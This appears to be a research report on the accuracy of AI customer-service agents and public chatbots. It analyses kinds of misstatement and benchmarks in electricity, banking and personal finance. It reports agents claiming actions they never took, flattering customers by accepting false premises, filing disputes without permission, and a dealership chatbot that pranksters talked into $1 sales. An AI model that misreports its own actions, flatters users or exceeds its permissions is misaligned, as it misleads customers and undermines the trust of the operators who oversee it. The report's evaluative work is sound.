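New York City's chatbot gave different users different answers to the same question. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but ten colleagues then asked the same question and all got the wrong answer. An auditor who asked only once and got the first reply would have passed the chatbot on this rule. Later, a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and received a firm no. The Markup entered the same wording twice and got two very different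 responses, although the city may have been changing the system at the time.

Reviewers can find these errors by grouping conversations by question and comparing the conclusions of the answers. Some differences are legitimate, because two customers may have different tariffs or policies. If nothing in their accounts explains the difference, at least one of them was probably misinformed.

### Promises the agent cannot keep

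A model can write "I've opened a case for you", as support staff often do, without using the tool that opens one. This may have happened to the bank customer whose promised disputes never appeared. A model may also promise something that the firm would never approve. In December 2023, pranksters got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell vehicles for a dollar.

Statements that the agent has done something and dates by which something will happen are signs of this error, and both are easy to search for. Each needs a matching entry in the record of the agent's tool calls. The harm can grow with time because a customer who believes a case is open has no reason to follow up as a deadline approaches.

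### Agreement with a false premise

Customers' questions often contain assumptions. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to accept those assumptions.

Suppose a patient writes, "I know I can have coffee before my fasting blood test, but is milk all right?" The clinic allows only water. An agent that replies "No, drink it black" answers the question about milk but confirms the patient's mistaken belief that coffee is allowed. A reviewer who checks only the agent's sentences can miss this, because the false statement is in the patient's message. Reviewers can catch such errors by listing the customer's assumptions and checking them as they check the agent's claims.

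The design of a test can also hide the problem. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the Open Data Institute's tests, treats a reply that points out a mistaken assumption without answering the question as an abstention, and gives it no score for accuracy. An operator who adopted this scheme unchanged might give an agent no credit for correcting a patient's mistaken assumption.

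### Which errors customers judge most severe

*LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* (2025) adapts earlier classifications of models' errors to customer service and reports a survey of 274 potential users about the errors. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, wrote it with boost.ai, which sells chatbots to banks, insurers and other firms.

According to boost.ai's summary, the framework separates "factual inconsistency", meaning incorrect information, from errors such as misunderstanding the request, self-contradiction and leaving information out. Respondents thought every type of error could damage their trust, but they rated incorrect information as significantly more serious than any other. They reasoned that a chatbot is of no use to people who cannot rely on its answers, and they worried about what could happen to someone who acted on a wrong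 answer, particularly to that person's finances. If an insurer's agent wrongly told a customer that a policy covered a loss, the customer might complain or sue. Respondents were more forgiving of errors they could see at once, provided they had some way to get the problem solved.

The framework's main category, incorrect information, is too broad for an auditor because it includes invented policies, outdated rules and wrong figures, which each need a different fix. The survey also measured how serious people thought the errors were, not how much harm they caused. This matters most for omissions, which respondents judged more leniently than falsehoods. As boost.ai points out, customers can forgive an omission only if they notice it, and the customer without the Platinum Plan finds out when the insurer refuses the claim.

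Boost.ai recommends that a language model interpret the request and pass sensitive subjects to agents that follow fixed rules. The company sells this design, and the survey did not compare designs. A rule-based agent can also omit an exclusion, although boost.ai says it "cannot". It will do so every time if the person who wrote its script forgot to include that exclusion.

### Why customers and automatic checks miss errors

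Customers who do not know the answer have to judge a reply largely by how it sounds, and a model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Models also seldom show hesitation, which would be a useful warning. Majithia and colleagues asked 11 models thousands of questions about British public services without giving them any documents. When the models also received no sample answers, none declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions.

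The replies also contained an average of 5 to 17 more separate claims than the reference answers, depending on the model, so readers had more text in which to overlook the condition that mattered. The second International AI Safety Report, which Computer Weekly quotes, says that people follow bad automated advice because they miss signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

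Customer feedback is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. New York's chatbot had a form for reporting mistakes and a five-star rating system, but a restaurant owner who was pleased to be told, wrongly, that the business could go cash-free had no reason to complain. Cursor's customers exposed the invented device limit partly because they were developers who compared their experiences on public forums such as Hacker News, which few people do with boiler cover.

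An automatic check that uses a model to judge whether each claim in an answer is supported cannot detect a missing exception, because it tests only the claims the answer makes. Detecting the omission requires a second check that compares the answer with the facts a complete answer should contain.

Majithia and colleagues combine precision and recall into a score called F1@K. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. F1@K is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

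Suppose a customer asks whether home insurance covers a burst pipe, and the reference answer contains four facts:

- the policy covers the damage;
- the customer pays the first £350;
- the customer must report the damage within 30 days;
- the cover lapses if the home has been empty for more than 60 days.

If an agent gives the first three facts but leaves out the one about the empty home, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its score is about 0.86. That looks good even if the customer has been abroad since the spring and the missing fact decides the insurance claim. If the agent adds that the insurer pays everything above £350, the judge may count this as a fourth supported claim, which would raise both recall and the score to 1 even though the answer still omits the empty home.

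Long answers make it likely that recall will reach its maximum whether or not a reply covers every fact in the reference answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies averaged almost 17 more claims than the reference answers, and half of the replies scored at least 0.92. For a reply to score that high, the judge must have accepted at least 86% of its claims. With ten facts in the reference, that would mean about 23 supported claims out of 27, enough for maximum recall even if the reply missed some of the ten facts.

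A better check would look for each expected fact in the answer. Somebody would first have to decide which facts a complete answer needs, and that depends on the customer. Majithia and colleagues avoided scoring answers directly against government web pages because one page may contain separate rules for people under 18 and for people who are not British citizens, and a judge would have to work out which applied. A check on individual facts would still pass an answer that gave the steps of the insurer's approval procedure in the wrong order, because it tests each step separately.

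### Ranking the kinds by harm and difficulty of detection

The ranking below is a judgement based on the mechanisms and cases above, since none of these sources measured customers' losses by kind of error. Harm combines what a customer could lose by acting on the answer with how many customers are likely to receive it. Difficulty assumes that a reviewer reads one conversation at a time with the knowledge base open. The ranking will differ between services. In a clinic, for example, a wrong figure for a dose belongs at the top.

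| Kind of misstatement | Harm (1 = greatest) | Detection (1 = hardest) | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing exception or deadline | 1 | 2 | The customer can lose money or a right, though every sentence is true |
| Rule from another time or place | 2 | 3 | It can mislead everyone who asks, and a genuine document may support it |
| Invented policy | 3 | 8 | Customers may give up something they are entitled to, but no document supports the rule |
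| Promise the agent cannot keep | 4 | 6 | The customer stops pursuing the matter, and only the tool record exposes the error |
| Agreement with a false premise | 5 | 4 | The customer already means to act on the mistake, which appears in the question |
| Steps in the wrong order | 6 | 5 | The customer may lose a payment, though each step is genuine |
| Wrong figure | 7 | 9 | The firm can often refund the difference, and software can compare many amounts with the account |
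| Answer that changes | 8 | 1 | Some customers get the right answer, and one conversation rarely shows that others did not |
| Real citation for a wrong claim | 9 | 7 | It makes another error more convincing, but opening the source exposes it |

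## How often electricity answers are wrong

Published tests of electricity answers measure different things, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. The most relevant is ElectriQ, which tested 13 language models in 2025 on enquiries to a Chinese electricity company. The best model averaged about 67 out of 100 for matching the rules in force. In May 2026 a Japanese comparison firm found that about 38% of the electricity costs ChatGPT quoted were correct. EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, has tested newer models, but on questions for engineers. None of the three tested an agent that a utility runs for its own customers.

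### ElectriQ's calls and tickets

Wang and Peng began with 1.2 million recorded customer calls. They removed calls that were unrelated to electricity service, contained less than 30 seconds of speech or were more than 20% silence, which left 818,000. They transcribed these and kept only conversations of 3 to 15 turns that contained at least ten electricity terms. That left 48,367 conversations, and GPT-4o removed hesitations and repetition from the transcripts.

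Their second source was about a million service tickets from 95598, the hotline of State Grid, China's largest electricity company. Each ticket has a label and a short description, such as a customer reporting sparks on a line, but no conversation, so Wang and Peng had GPT-4o write 500,000 conversations based on the tickets and a knowledge base of electricity procedures. Five models scored the conversations and experts decided the cases where the models disagreed, which left 412,397. Wang and Peng used these only for training.

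The dialogues cover six service domains, with subjects such as bills, prices and equipment faults. For the test, the researchers selected 1,000 real conversations, which are cleaner than those a supplier's agent would receive. The limit on silence probably removed many calls in which staff had to look something up, and the ten-term minimum removed customers who said little more than "my bill looks wrong".

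The 13 models varied widely in size, which researchers measure in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

- five large models: GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3;
- two medium-sized models: Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B;
- four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Command R 7B and Gemma 7B;
- two older models with under a billion: mT5-base and BART-large.

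### How the citation score works

Statutory Citation Correctness (SCC) is the ElectriQ measure that comes closest to detecting misstatements. The 70, 20 and 10 points described earlier combine as follows:

SCC = 100 × (0.7F + 0.2R + 0.1C)

F, or field accuracy, is the share of required facts that the answer gets right. R, also between 0 and 1, covers region, version and date. C is 1 if the answer cites a source and 0 if it doesn't. If F is below 0.5, the score cannot exceed 60.

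The British household with the 20-month bill can serve as an example, although ElectriQ covers only Chinese rules. Suppose a complete answer needs five facts:

- the supplier can charge only for the past 12 months;
- the 12 months run back from the date of the bill;
- the charges for April to November 2025 must go;
- the household still owes £750;
- an earlier bill for the same units could change the result.

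An agent gives the first three, so F is 0.6. It has the right country but quotes the 2007 wording, so a scorer gives it an R of 0.5. It also links to Ofgem, so C is 1. The score is 42 + 10 + 10 = 62, even though the agent has not told the household that it still owes £750.

The cap of 60, which applies only when F is below 0.5, rarely changes a score. An answer with full marks for region, version, date and citation scores 70F + 30, which exceeds 60 only if F is above 30/70, or about 0.43. The cap can therefore lower a score only when F is between about 0.43 and 0.5. Even then, it does so only if the answer cites a source and has an R above 0.75, and it removes less than five points. In the household's case, F moves in steps of 0.2, so it never falls in that range and the cap has no effect. An answer with only two of the five facts could still score 58.

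The formula has other gaps that matter to a compliance team. If all five facts count equally, an answer loses 14 points for leaving one out, whether that fact decides the case or is a detail. The formula also deducts nothing for false additions, so an agent that gave all five facts correctly, cited the current rule and then invented a £25 administration fee would score 100. An agent that passed a difficult case to staff without stating the rule would get no points for facts, even if handover was the right decision.

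ElectriQ's second compliance measure is long-dialogue consistency (LDC). For example, a customer who mentions a prepayment meter at the start should still receive answers about prepayment ten turns later. Scoring each answer separately can miss such inconsistencies. Wang and Peng report the LDC results in a supplement, apart from the main scores. Long conversations are rare in their data, where calls average about six rounds.

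### What a score of 67 means

Without retrieval or fine-tuning, the five large models scored about 66 to 67 on SCC, and the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 58 to 59. Wang and Peng concluded that size alone does little to improve citation accuracy when a model has no access to the rules. Retrieval and fine-tuning raised the scores.

A score of 67 does not mean that 67% of the answers were right, because SCC gives partial credit. Very different sets of 100 answers produce the same average:

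| 100 answers that average about 67 | Answers with every fact, region, version and date right |
|---|---|
| Every answer has 60% of the facts, an R of 0.75 and a citation | 0 |
| 53 are perfect; 47 have no correct facts but fit the region, version and date and cite a source | 53 |
| 67 are perfect; 33 score zero | 67 |
| 74 are right but cite nothing; 26 score almost zero | 74 |

The last row is the most favourable case. An answer with every fact, region, version and date right scores at least 90. The large models averaged 67, so at most 67/90 of their answers, or about 74%, can have been fully right. At least a quarter contained an error or left out a required fact. For the smaller models, which averaged 59, at least about a third did.

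The true shares are probably much higher than these minimums, which would be exact only if nearly every flawed answer scored close to zero. But some flawed answers may have left out only a minor fact, without misleading anyone. The published averages do not show how many customers would have acted on a serious error.

Wang and Peng also had answers rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They chose these after analysing 12,450 customer complaints and interviewing 30 industry experts. One of the four, professionalism, concerns accuracy. A rating of 3 means that most terms and concepts in the answer are accurate, and 4 means that all of them are. Averaging the published ratings within each group of models shows how little the large ones gained on this point:

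| Average rating before retrieval or extra training | Five large models | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism, rated by models | 3.23 | 3.15 |
| Professionalism, rated by experts | 3.19 | 3.10 |
| Readability, rated by models | 4.36 | 3.24 |
| Readability, rated by experts | 4.39 | 3.29 |

The large models scored more than a point higher for writing clearly but less than a tenth of a point higher for using electricity concepts accurately. A manager who compared the two groups by reading sample replies would probably have overestimated the difference in accuracy.

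### How far to trust ElectriQ

GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the test and also judged the quality of the answers. A model may favor answers that resemble its own, so Wang and Peng asked five experts to review 200 samples. Agreement between the experts and the models was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The published ratings give little sign that the model judges favoured themselves as a group. Both they and the experts gave the five models an average of 3.89 across all four qualities. The order within the group is less reliable. The model judges put Claude 3 first for professionalism, while the experts put it third, behind GPT-4o and Grok 3. Such small differences are a poor basis for a supplier to choose between these models.

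The paper also contains errors. In the current version's case study, a question about an outage is followed by an answer about a bill. The answers in an earlier version fitted the question, so this is probably an editing mistake rather than something a model wrote. Wang and Peng also put the dataset at 550,000 dialogues, but the parts they list add up to about 465,000. The larger figure seems to include generated conversations that were removed during screening. These errors don't show that the SCC scores are wrong, but they are a reason to rerun the test before basing an expensive decision on it.

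ElectriQ's lack of live customer accounts is a more serious limit for an operator. In one published example, a customer asks why their bill has risen so much, to 350 yuan. The reference answer suggests greater appliance use, a change in rates or a meter reading problem, and the models give similar lists. These causes are plausible, but the customer wants to know which one applies. A deployed agent could find out by comparing the last two meter readings, or it could retrieve the wrong month and give a precise but false answer, and ElectriQ does not measure either outcome.

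ElectriQ tested no human agents, so it cannot show whether the hotline's own staff would do better or worse than 67. Wang and Peng describe staff knowledge as inconsistent.

The models are also old. Developers have since replaced all five large ones with much more capable models, so 67 is not a reliable estimate of how a model on sale in December 2026 would score. The underlying problem will outlast these models, because even a better model has to be given any tariff that changed after its training ended.

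### Quoting prices in Japan

The comparison firm Cracierge tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT between 8 and 20 May 2026. It asked 200 questions about which electricity company a single-person household should choose and checked the replies against the companies' official information and rates, according to PR Times' *ChatGPT 'Recommended Utility Company' Answers Tested 100 Times* (2026).

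ChatGPT recommended a company without asking where the household was or how much electricity it used. It named the same company first in 81 of 100 answers, and 67 contained misleading explanations. When Cracierge supplied detailed conditions, about 38% of the costs ChatGPT gave were correct. About 30% of its suggestions did not match the lowest price available. Cracierge judged that none of the answers was a safe basis for signing a contract, and that 71 of them would cause a loss or other harm.

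Cracierge has an interest in this result because it runs comparison and price-simulation services for electricity, gas and internet, and it may lose customers who ask ChatGPT instead. It also decided what counted as misleading or harmful. The cost figure is easier to check than those judgements because official rates exist, but it depends on how close an amount had to be to count as correct, and a ¥20 error in a monthly bill would matter much less to a household than a ¥2,000 error.

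Japanese electricity prices are hard to get right for any system that relies on old web pages. Most bills include a fuel-cost adjustment, which passes on changes in the price of fuel for power stations. According to *電気・ガスの契約トラブルなどに気をつけましょう* (2026), a notice from Japan's energy market watchdog (電力・ガス取引監視等委員会) and two consumer bodies, the adjustment changes every month and companies often calculate it in their own way. If a household uses 250 kilowatt-hours a month and its supplier's adjustment rises by ¥1 per kilowatt-hour, the bill rises by ¥250 and last month's correct answer becomes wrong, even though the unit rates in the tariff have not changed.

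The same notice warns that some retailers' websites were misleading. These retailers left the fuel-cost adjustment out of their price simulations, which made their prices look better than competitors', or did not properly explain plans whose rates follow the wholesale market. A chatbot that read those pages could repeat the error, and so could a supplier's own service agent if its knowledge base included the marketing pages.

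The 38% figure applies to a public chatbot comparing many companies. A supplier's agent has an easier task because it needs only that supplier's tariffs and can leave the calculation to ordinary software. It would still need to ask for the customer's area and consumption before quoting a cost, so the part of Cracierge's result most relevant to a supplier is that ChatGPT did not ask for them.

Wrong answers may not stop customers from using AI. In an earlier survey by Cracierge, 65% of respondents said AI had given them incorrect answers, yet 81.2% wanted to keep using it. Some customers will therefore already have a wrong price in mind when they contact their supplier, and an agent that accepts their figure will confirm the error.

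### EPRI's questions for engineers

EPRI's benchmark covers the electricity industry more broadly. According to the American Public Power Association, 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, using public sources that included EPRI's own reports. EPRI tested models on the questions in three phases, first as multiple choice, then as multiple choice with web search, and finally as open-ended questions with web search. It ran each model three times in every phase.

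EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from November of that year, gives the scores of four models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

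These scores count an easy question once, a medium one twice and a hard one three times. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that got 90% of the easy questions, 70% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones right would answer 70% of all questions correctly but score about 63%. GPT-5's 67% is therefore not the share of questions it answered correctly. It also can't be compared with GPT-4o's similar score on ElectriQ, which uses a different formula and different questions.

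For anyone planning a test, the most useful finding is that scores fell by 21 to 36 percentage points when the questions changed from multiple-choice to open-ended. Guessing explains only a small part of the fall. With four options per question, a model that could answer 84% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 88%, a gain of only four points. A model can also often pick out a correct statement that it would not have produced unaided, and an open answer gives it more chances to leave something out. Customers do not supply four options, so a vendor's multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well its agent will answer them.

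Open-ended questions also made the results vary more between runs. On expert-level questions, the top models scored between 46% and 71%, according to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025).

Web search raised the multiple-choice scores by at most four points. The models already answered most of those questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, and EPRI warns that a search can also return irrelevant or misleading material. Retrieval may still help a supplier, because its agent needs internal policies that no model has seen, whereas EPRI's questions came from public sources that the models may have seen in training.

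EPRI's benchmark is weak evidence about customer service because it tests professional knowledge of the grid. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) described the questions as ones that electrical engineers, planners and other grid professionals should know. EPRI Journal also discusses professional uses, such as summarising technical documents and drafting procedures. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a back bill usually lacks the training to doubt it, unlike an engineer who asks about a transformer. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) likewise tested power-engineering problems that customers do not ask about.

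### Evidence from live services

These tests do not give a supplier an outside error rate to compare with its own. EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* still lists pilots to measure accuracy in utilities' daily work as the next phase. Chinese utilities have gone further in building their own models. State Grid launched Bright Power in 2024, and China Southern Power Grid released an upgraded version of its MegaWatt model in 2025. Wang and Peng note that both are closed systems with no public evaluation method, so outsiders cannot compare them with the 13 models in ElectriQ.

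Suppliers and vendors may instead offer figures on how many enquiries their software handles without staff. Wang and Peng mention that older automated systems in some regions cut the share of calls passed to staff to below 60%. That share measures staff workload, so it also falls when an agent wrongly tells 1,000 households that they must pay for energy used 20 months ago, and they accept the answer and hang up. A buyer given such a figure should ask how many of the conversations handled without staff were later checked against the rules and the customer's account, and how many of those answers were wrong.

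## How often banking and personal-finance answers are wrong

In a test of a simulated bank service desk, the best model completed about 25% of tasks when the test was published in March 2026 and about 51% by 1 December. Tests of public chatbots have found that as many as 57% of answers about personal finance were wrong or incomplete, but that figure counts an answer as a failure if it lacks a single required detail. None of these tests examined an agent that a bank runs for its own customers.

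### An invented bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks for the service agent of an invented bank called Rho-Bank. The bank's knowledge base has 698 documents covering fees, interest rates and internal procedures, such as how to replace a stolen card. Language models drafted the documents and people edited them. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one and worked through it by hand to confirm that it could be done.

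GPT-5.2 plays the customer, following a script that reveals facts in stages. On average, the agent needs information from 18.6 documents and must make 9.5 tool calls. It starts with 14 tools and can use 51 more only after finding them in the documents, so an agent that never finds the card-replacement procedure can't order a card. The agent passes only if a software check finds that the bank's final database matches the expected state.

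In one task, a customer wants to dispute a card transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. Shi and colleagues describe this task, as does Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a post by the company that developed the test and sells AI service agents. The agent has to:

1. check the customer's identity against two personal details, such as date of birth and phone number, and log the check;
2. find the bank's policies on disputes and on credit limits;
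3. notice that the bank automatically rejects a request for a higher limit while a dispute is pending;
4. find the tools for both jobs, settle the dispute, and only then request the higher limit;
5. refuse a later claim by the customer that contradicts the policy.

Many agents did the two jobs in the order the customer mentioned them. Each policy is easy to follow by itself, but the agent must read both before acting on either.

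Another customer asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. The agent has to open both new accounts before closing either old one, because Rho-Bank refuses business accounts to anyone with a closed account and opens savings accounts only for customers who have held another account for at least 14 days. Closing the current account would leave this customer with only a 12-day-old account.

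### Finding the documents and using them

Shi and colleagues varied what the agent could read, which separates failures of search from failures to apply what the search found.

| What the agent could read | Best share of tasks completed in one attempt | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.3% | Claude 4.5 Opus |
| All 698 documents, placed in the prompt | 11.9% | GPT-5.2 |
| Whatever it found by searching | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
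| Exactly the documents the task needs | 39.7% | Claude 4.5 Opus |

The result without documents is above zero because an agent can pass two of the 97 tasks without reading anything. Those two tasks test whether the agent avoids inventing an answer when the information is missing.

Putting the whole knowledge base in the prompt produced less than half the success rate of searching it, evidently because of the irrelevant documents. That comparison excludes Claude 4.5 Opus because the documents did not fit in its prompt.

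The best model failed about 60% of the tasks even when it was given exactly the right documents, so many of the errors did not come from the search software. The right documents also helped some models more than others. They raised Claude 4.5 Opus's score by 15 percentage points over its best result with search, but raised GPT-5.2's by only seven.

Response time also matters on a live service desk. GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of the tasks with extended reasoning, where the model works through a problem at length before replying, and 11.6% without it, using the same search method. With extended reasoning, its median reply took about three minutes, and few customers would wait that long in a chat window. Claude 4.5 Opus completed 24.7% of the tasks with a median reply time of 21 seconds.

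### Four attempts at the same task

Many customers bring a bank the same problem, so the bank needs to know whether its agent gets that problem right every time. Shi and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k independent attempts. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first task in one attempt, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on, then:

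pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p₉₇^k) / 97

In one configuration, GPT-5.2 used search software that matches passages by meaning. It completed 24.74% of tasks when given one attempt and 13.40% four times in a row. If every task had the same 24.74% chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have completed only about 0.4% (0.2474⁴) four times in a row. The actual figure was more than 30 times higher because successes and failures clustered in particular tasks.

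The published scores for one, two, three and four attempts are enough to work out how strong the clustering was. If the agent attempted each task four times, 13.40% of 97 means that it passed 13 tasks every time, and the other three scores determine the rest:

| Attempts passed, out of four | Number of tasks | Number expected if all tasks had the same odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | fewer than 1 |
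| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 41 |
| 0 | 57 | 31 |

The 57 tasks that the agent always failed are easier for a bank to manage, because a test will reveal them and the bank can send those enquiries to staff. A test is more likely to miss the 27 tasks that the agent sometimes passed. A bank that tried each task once would expect about 24 passes, about 11 of them on tasks that the agent failed at other times.

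The configuration with the best single-attempt score, 25.52%, passed only nine tasks in all four attempts. A bank choosing between the two by that score would have picked the less reliable one.

### Why the agents failed

To find common causes, Shi and colleagues had language models write an explanation of each failure and then grouped the explanations. They describe four groups:

- **Unwarranted assumptions and poor searching (about 23%).** A customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed that this meant credit cards and recommended several, although other types of account had referral bonuses too.
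- **Products that affect each other (about 14.5%).** A customer wanted the highest possible savings rate. Many agents recommended an account whose rate rises if the customer also takes out a particular credit card, but another account paid more without the card.
- **Steps in the wrong order (about 5%).** The credit-limit task belongs here.
- **Trusting the customer's claims (about 4%).** The system showed that a dispute was still under review. The customer said that the bank had approved it and asked for the money, and many agents went ahead without checking.

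These groups cover less than half of the failures. The shares also depend on which tasks Shi and colleagues wrote. Few tasks may have tested the order of steps, so the 5% for wrong order doesn't mean that agents are good at it. The referral example is probably the most useful for a bank, because the agent could have avoided the error by asking one question.

### A failed task is not always a false statement

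Sierra's test scores an agent on the final database records and not on what it wrote to the customer, so an agent could misquote an annual fee and still pass. An agent can also fail without telling the customer anything untrue. Sierra found that many models completed the expected actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a replacement card. The extra dispute changes the database, so the agent fails.

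The all-or-nothing scoring also makes long tasks hard to pass. If an agent got each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete all ten in only 35% of attempts. An agent with a 25% success rate may therefore get most individual steps right, but a single error can still harm a customer, for example by leaving a stolen card active.

Rho-Bank's customers also differ from a real bank's, because Shi and colleagues designed the tasks around complications, whereas many real customers only want to know a balance or an opening time. In other respects the test is easier than real work. The simulated customers write clearly, and the method of generating the documents minimized accidental contradictions, which are more common in most banks' files. Like ElectriQ, the test has no results from human staff for comparison.

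### Scores since March 2026

Later in 2026, Sierra tested 11 newer versions of leading models. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 37.4% of the tasks in one attempt and 20.6% in all four attempts. Some of the improvement over March may come from a change in the set-up, since Sierra let each model choose among three search methods. But GPT-5.5 also wrote more precise queries and made fewer searches, 9.1 per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Sierra found that the strongest agents searched again when the customer mentioned something new, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on those results.

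The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The test has 97 tasks, each worth about one percentage point, so the three models are less than one task apart. Other factors, such as cost, speed and results over repeated attempts, are a better basis for a bank to choose between them.

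The best score has doubled in nine months, so figures from the March paper no longer describe what a bank can buy. But testers give models different search tools, and a benchmark's maintainers may correct its tasks after release. Before treating a higher score as progress, a buyer should check that both results used the same version of the tasks and the same set-up.

Buyers should also ask which test a vendor is quoting. According to Sierra, leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in its older airline, retail and telecom tests. Those tests give the agent most of its tools and procedures at the start. A bank whose agent has to find the right procedure among hundreds of documents should expect results closer to the banking scores.

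### Asking public chatbots about money

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six public chatbots. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel, so the results do not measure financial accuracy alone. Experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, including whether they carried suitable warnings. Perplexity had the highest overall score, 71%, and Meta AI the lowest, 55%. ChatGPT, which respondents to the organisation's survey used most, scored 64%. Like ElectriQ's scores, these are average marks, not shares of correct answers.

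The researchers put a deliberate mistake in one question, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when the yearly limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and both gave advice that could lead someone to pay in £5,000 too much. A bank can test its own agent with the same kind of question, since customers often get limits slightly wrong.

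Jenkin's *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* reports a narrower check for the same organisation. On 10 March 2026, Jenkin asked the free version of ChatGPT about savings rates and compared the answers with that day's market data from Moneyfacts. Only the rates for regular savings accounts were right.

| Average rate | ChatGPT's figure | Moneyfacts |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-access savings | 2.15% | 2.4% |
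| One-year fixed savings | 3.85% | 3.79% |
| One-year fixed cash ISA | 3.85% | 3.76% |

Most of these errors would cost a saver little. A more expensive one came when Jenkin asked where to put £25,000. ChatGPT said that Marcus, a savings provider, paid 4.5%, but the actual rate was 3.75%, a difference of £187.50 a year on the full sum.

Whether some of the other answers count as errors depends on how strict the marking is. ChatGPT gave a range of 4.1% to 4.3% for the best one-year cash ISA, when the best available rate was 4.2%. Jenkin counted this as inaccurate. The range included the correct rate, but a saver looking for 4.3% would not have found it.

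ChatGPT also said that the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which repays savers if a bank fails, protected up to £85,000. The limit had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025, more than three months earlier. ChatGPT repeated the old figure when Jenkin asked about it directly, and gave the new one only when asked for its source. Understating the limit is less dangerous than overstating it, because it would lead a cautious saver to spread money across more banks than necessary. If the limit had fallen instead, the outdated figure could have left savings unprotected.

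Jenkin checked only one chatbot on one day, and its answers changed when he repeated the question. OpenAI replied that people researching products should use ChatGPT's search tool, because without it the model has no information about events after its training. The advice is sound, but a customer who doesn't know that a limit has changed has no particular reason to turn on search.

In a larger test published in 2026, Which? put 15 common personal-finance questions to the free versions of five chatbots. They scored between 58% (ChatGPT and Perplexity) and 67% (Gemini) for accuracy. They did best on questions with stable answers that are easy to find, such as how equity release works. Their errors included a savings product that did not exist, capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024 and a referral to a closed pensions advice service. Because the question about travel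 insurance for people with medical conditions did not mention Britain, three of the five gave information that applied in the United States.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own trial with search enabled gave different results. Google's objection is fair for the rankings, since Perplexity came top in September 2025 and joint last in the later test with different questions. But the individual errors do not depend on the sample size, and a bank can check its own agent for each of them.

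Language models seem to be relatively good at general guidance. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that AI advice encourages people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they age, but often adjusts badly to shocks such as losing a job. Jenkin likewise found ChatGPT's plan for the £25,000 mostly sensible, although several of its rates and limits were wrong.

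### What the 57% error rate counts

The largest of these tests is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), published in September. The firm asked 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and mortgages, and repeated each question so that it was asked five times. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. After Saturn excluded one retired model, the other 17 averaged 43% correct, which gives the widely quoted error rate of 57%.

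Saturn sells AI software that more than 750 financial advice firms use, so it stands to gain if advisers conclude that general chatbots are unsafe. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that Saturn has also been lobbying the FCA to regulate financial advice from AI. Chen treats coverage by more than a dozen other outlets as independent corroboration, but repeating a figure in a news story doesn't test it. The scoring rule and the choice of models therefore deserve a closer look.

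Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. An answer with four of five required facts, the right region and date, and a citation would score 86 out of 100 on ElectriQ but fail Saturn's test.

Randall reports how Saturn classified the failures. If each failure belongs to one type only, the shares can be converted into shares of all answers:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
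|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way no other type covers | 37.1% | about 21% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | about 10% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | about 3.5% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | about 1.3% |
| All other failures | 36.1% | about 21% |

Omissions in the top two rows account for about 32% of all answers. If none of them had mattered to the person asking, about 25% of answers would still have failed. Some omissions do matter, because a saver who isn't told about a deadline can miss it, but others would not change what anyone did. The published categories do not separate the two kinds, so the share of answers that would have misled a customer is probably below 57%, by an unknown amount.

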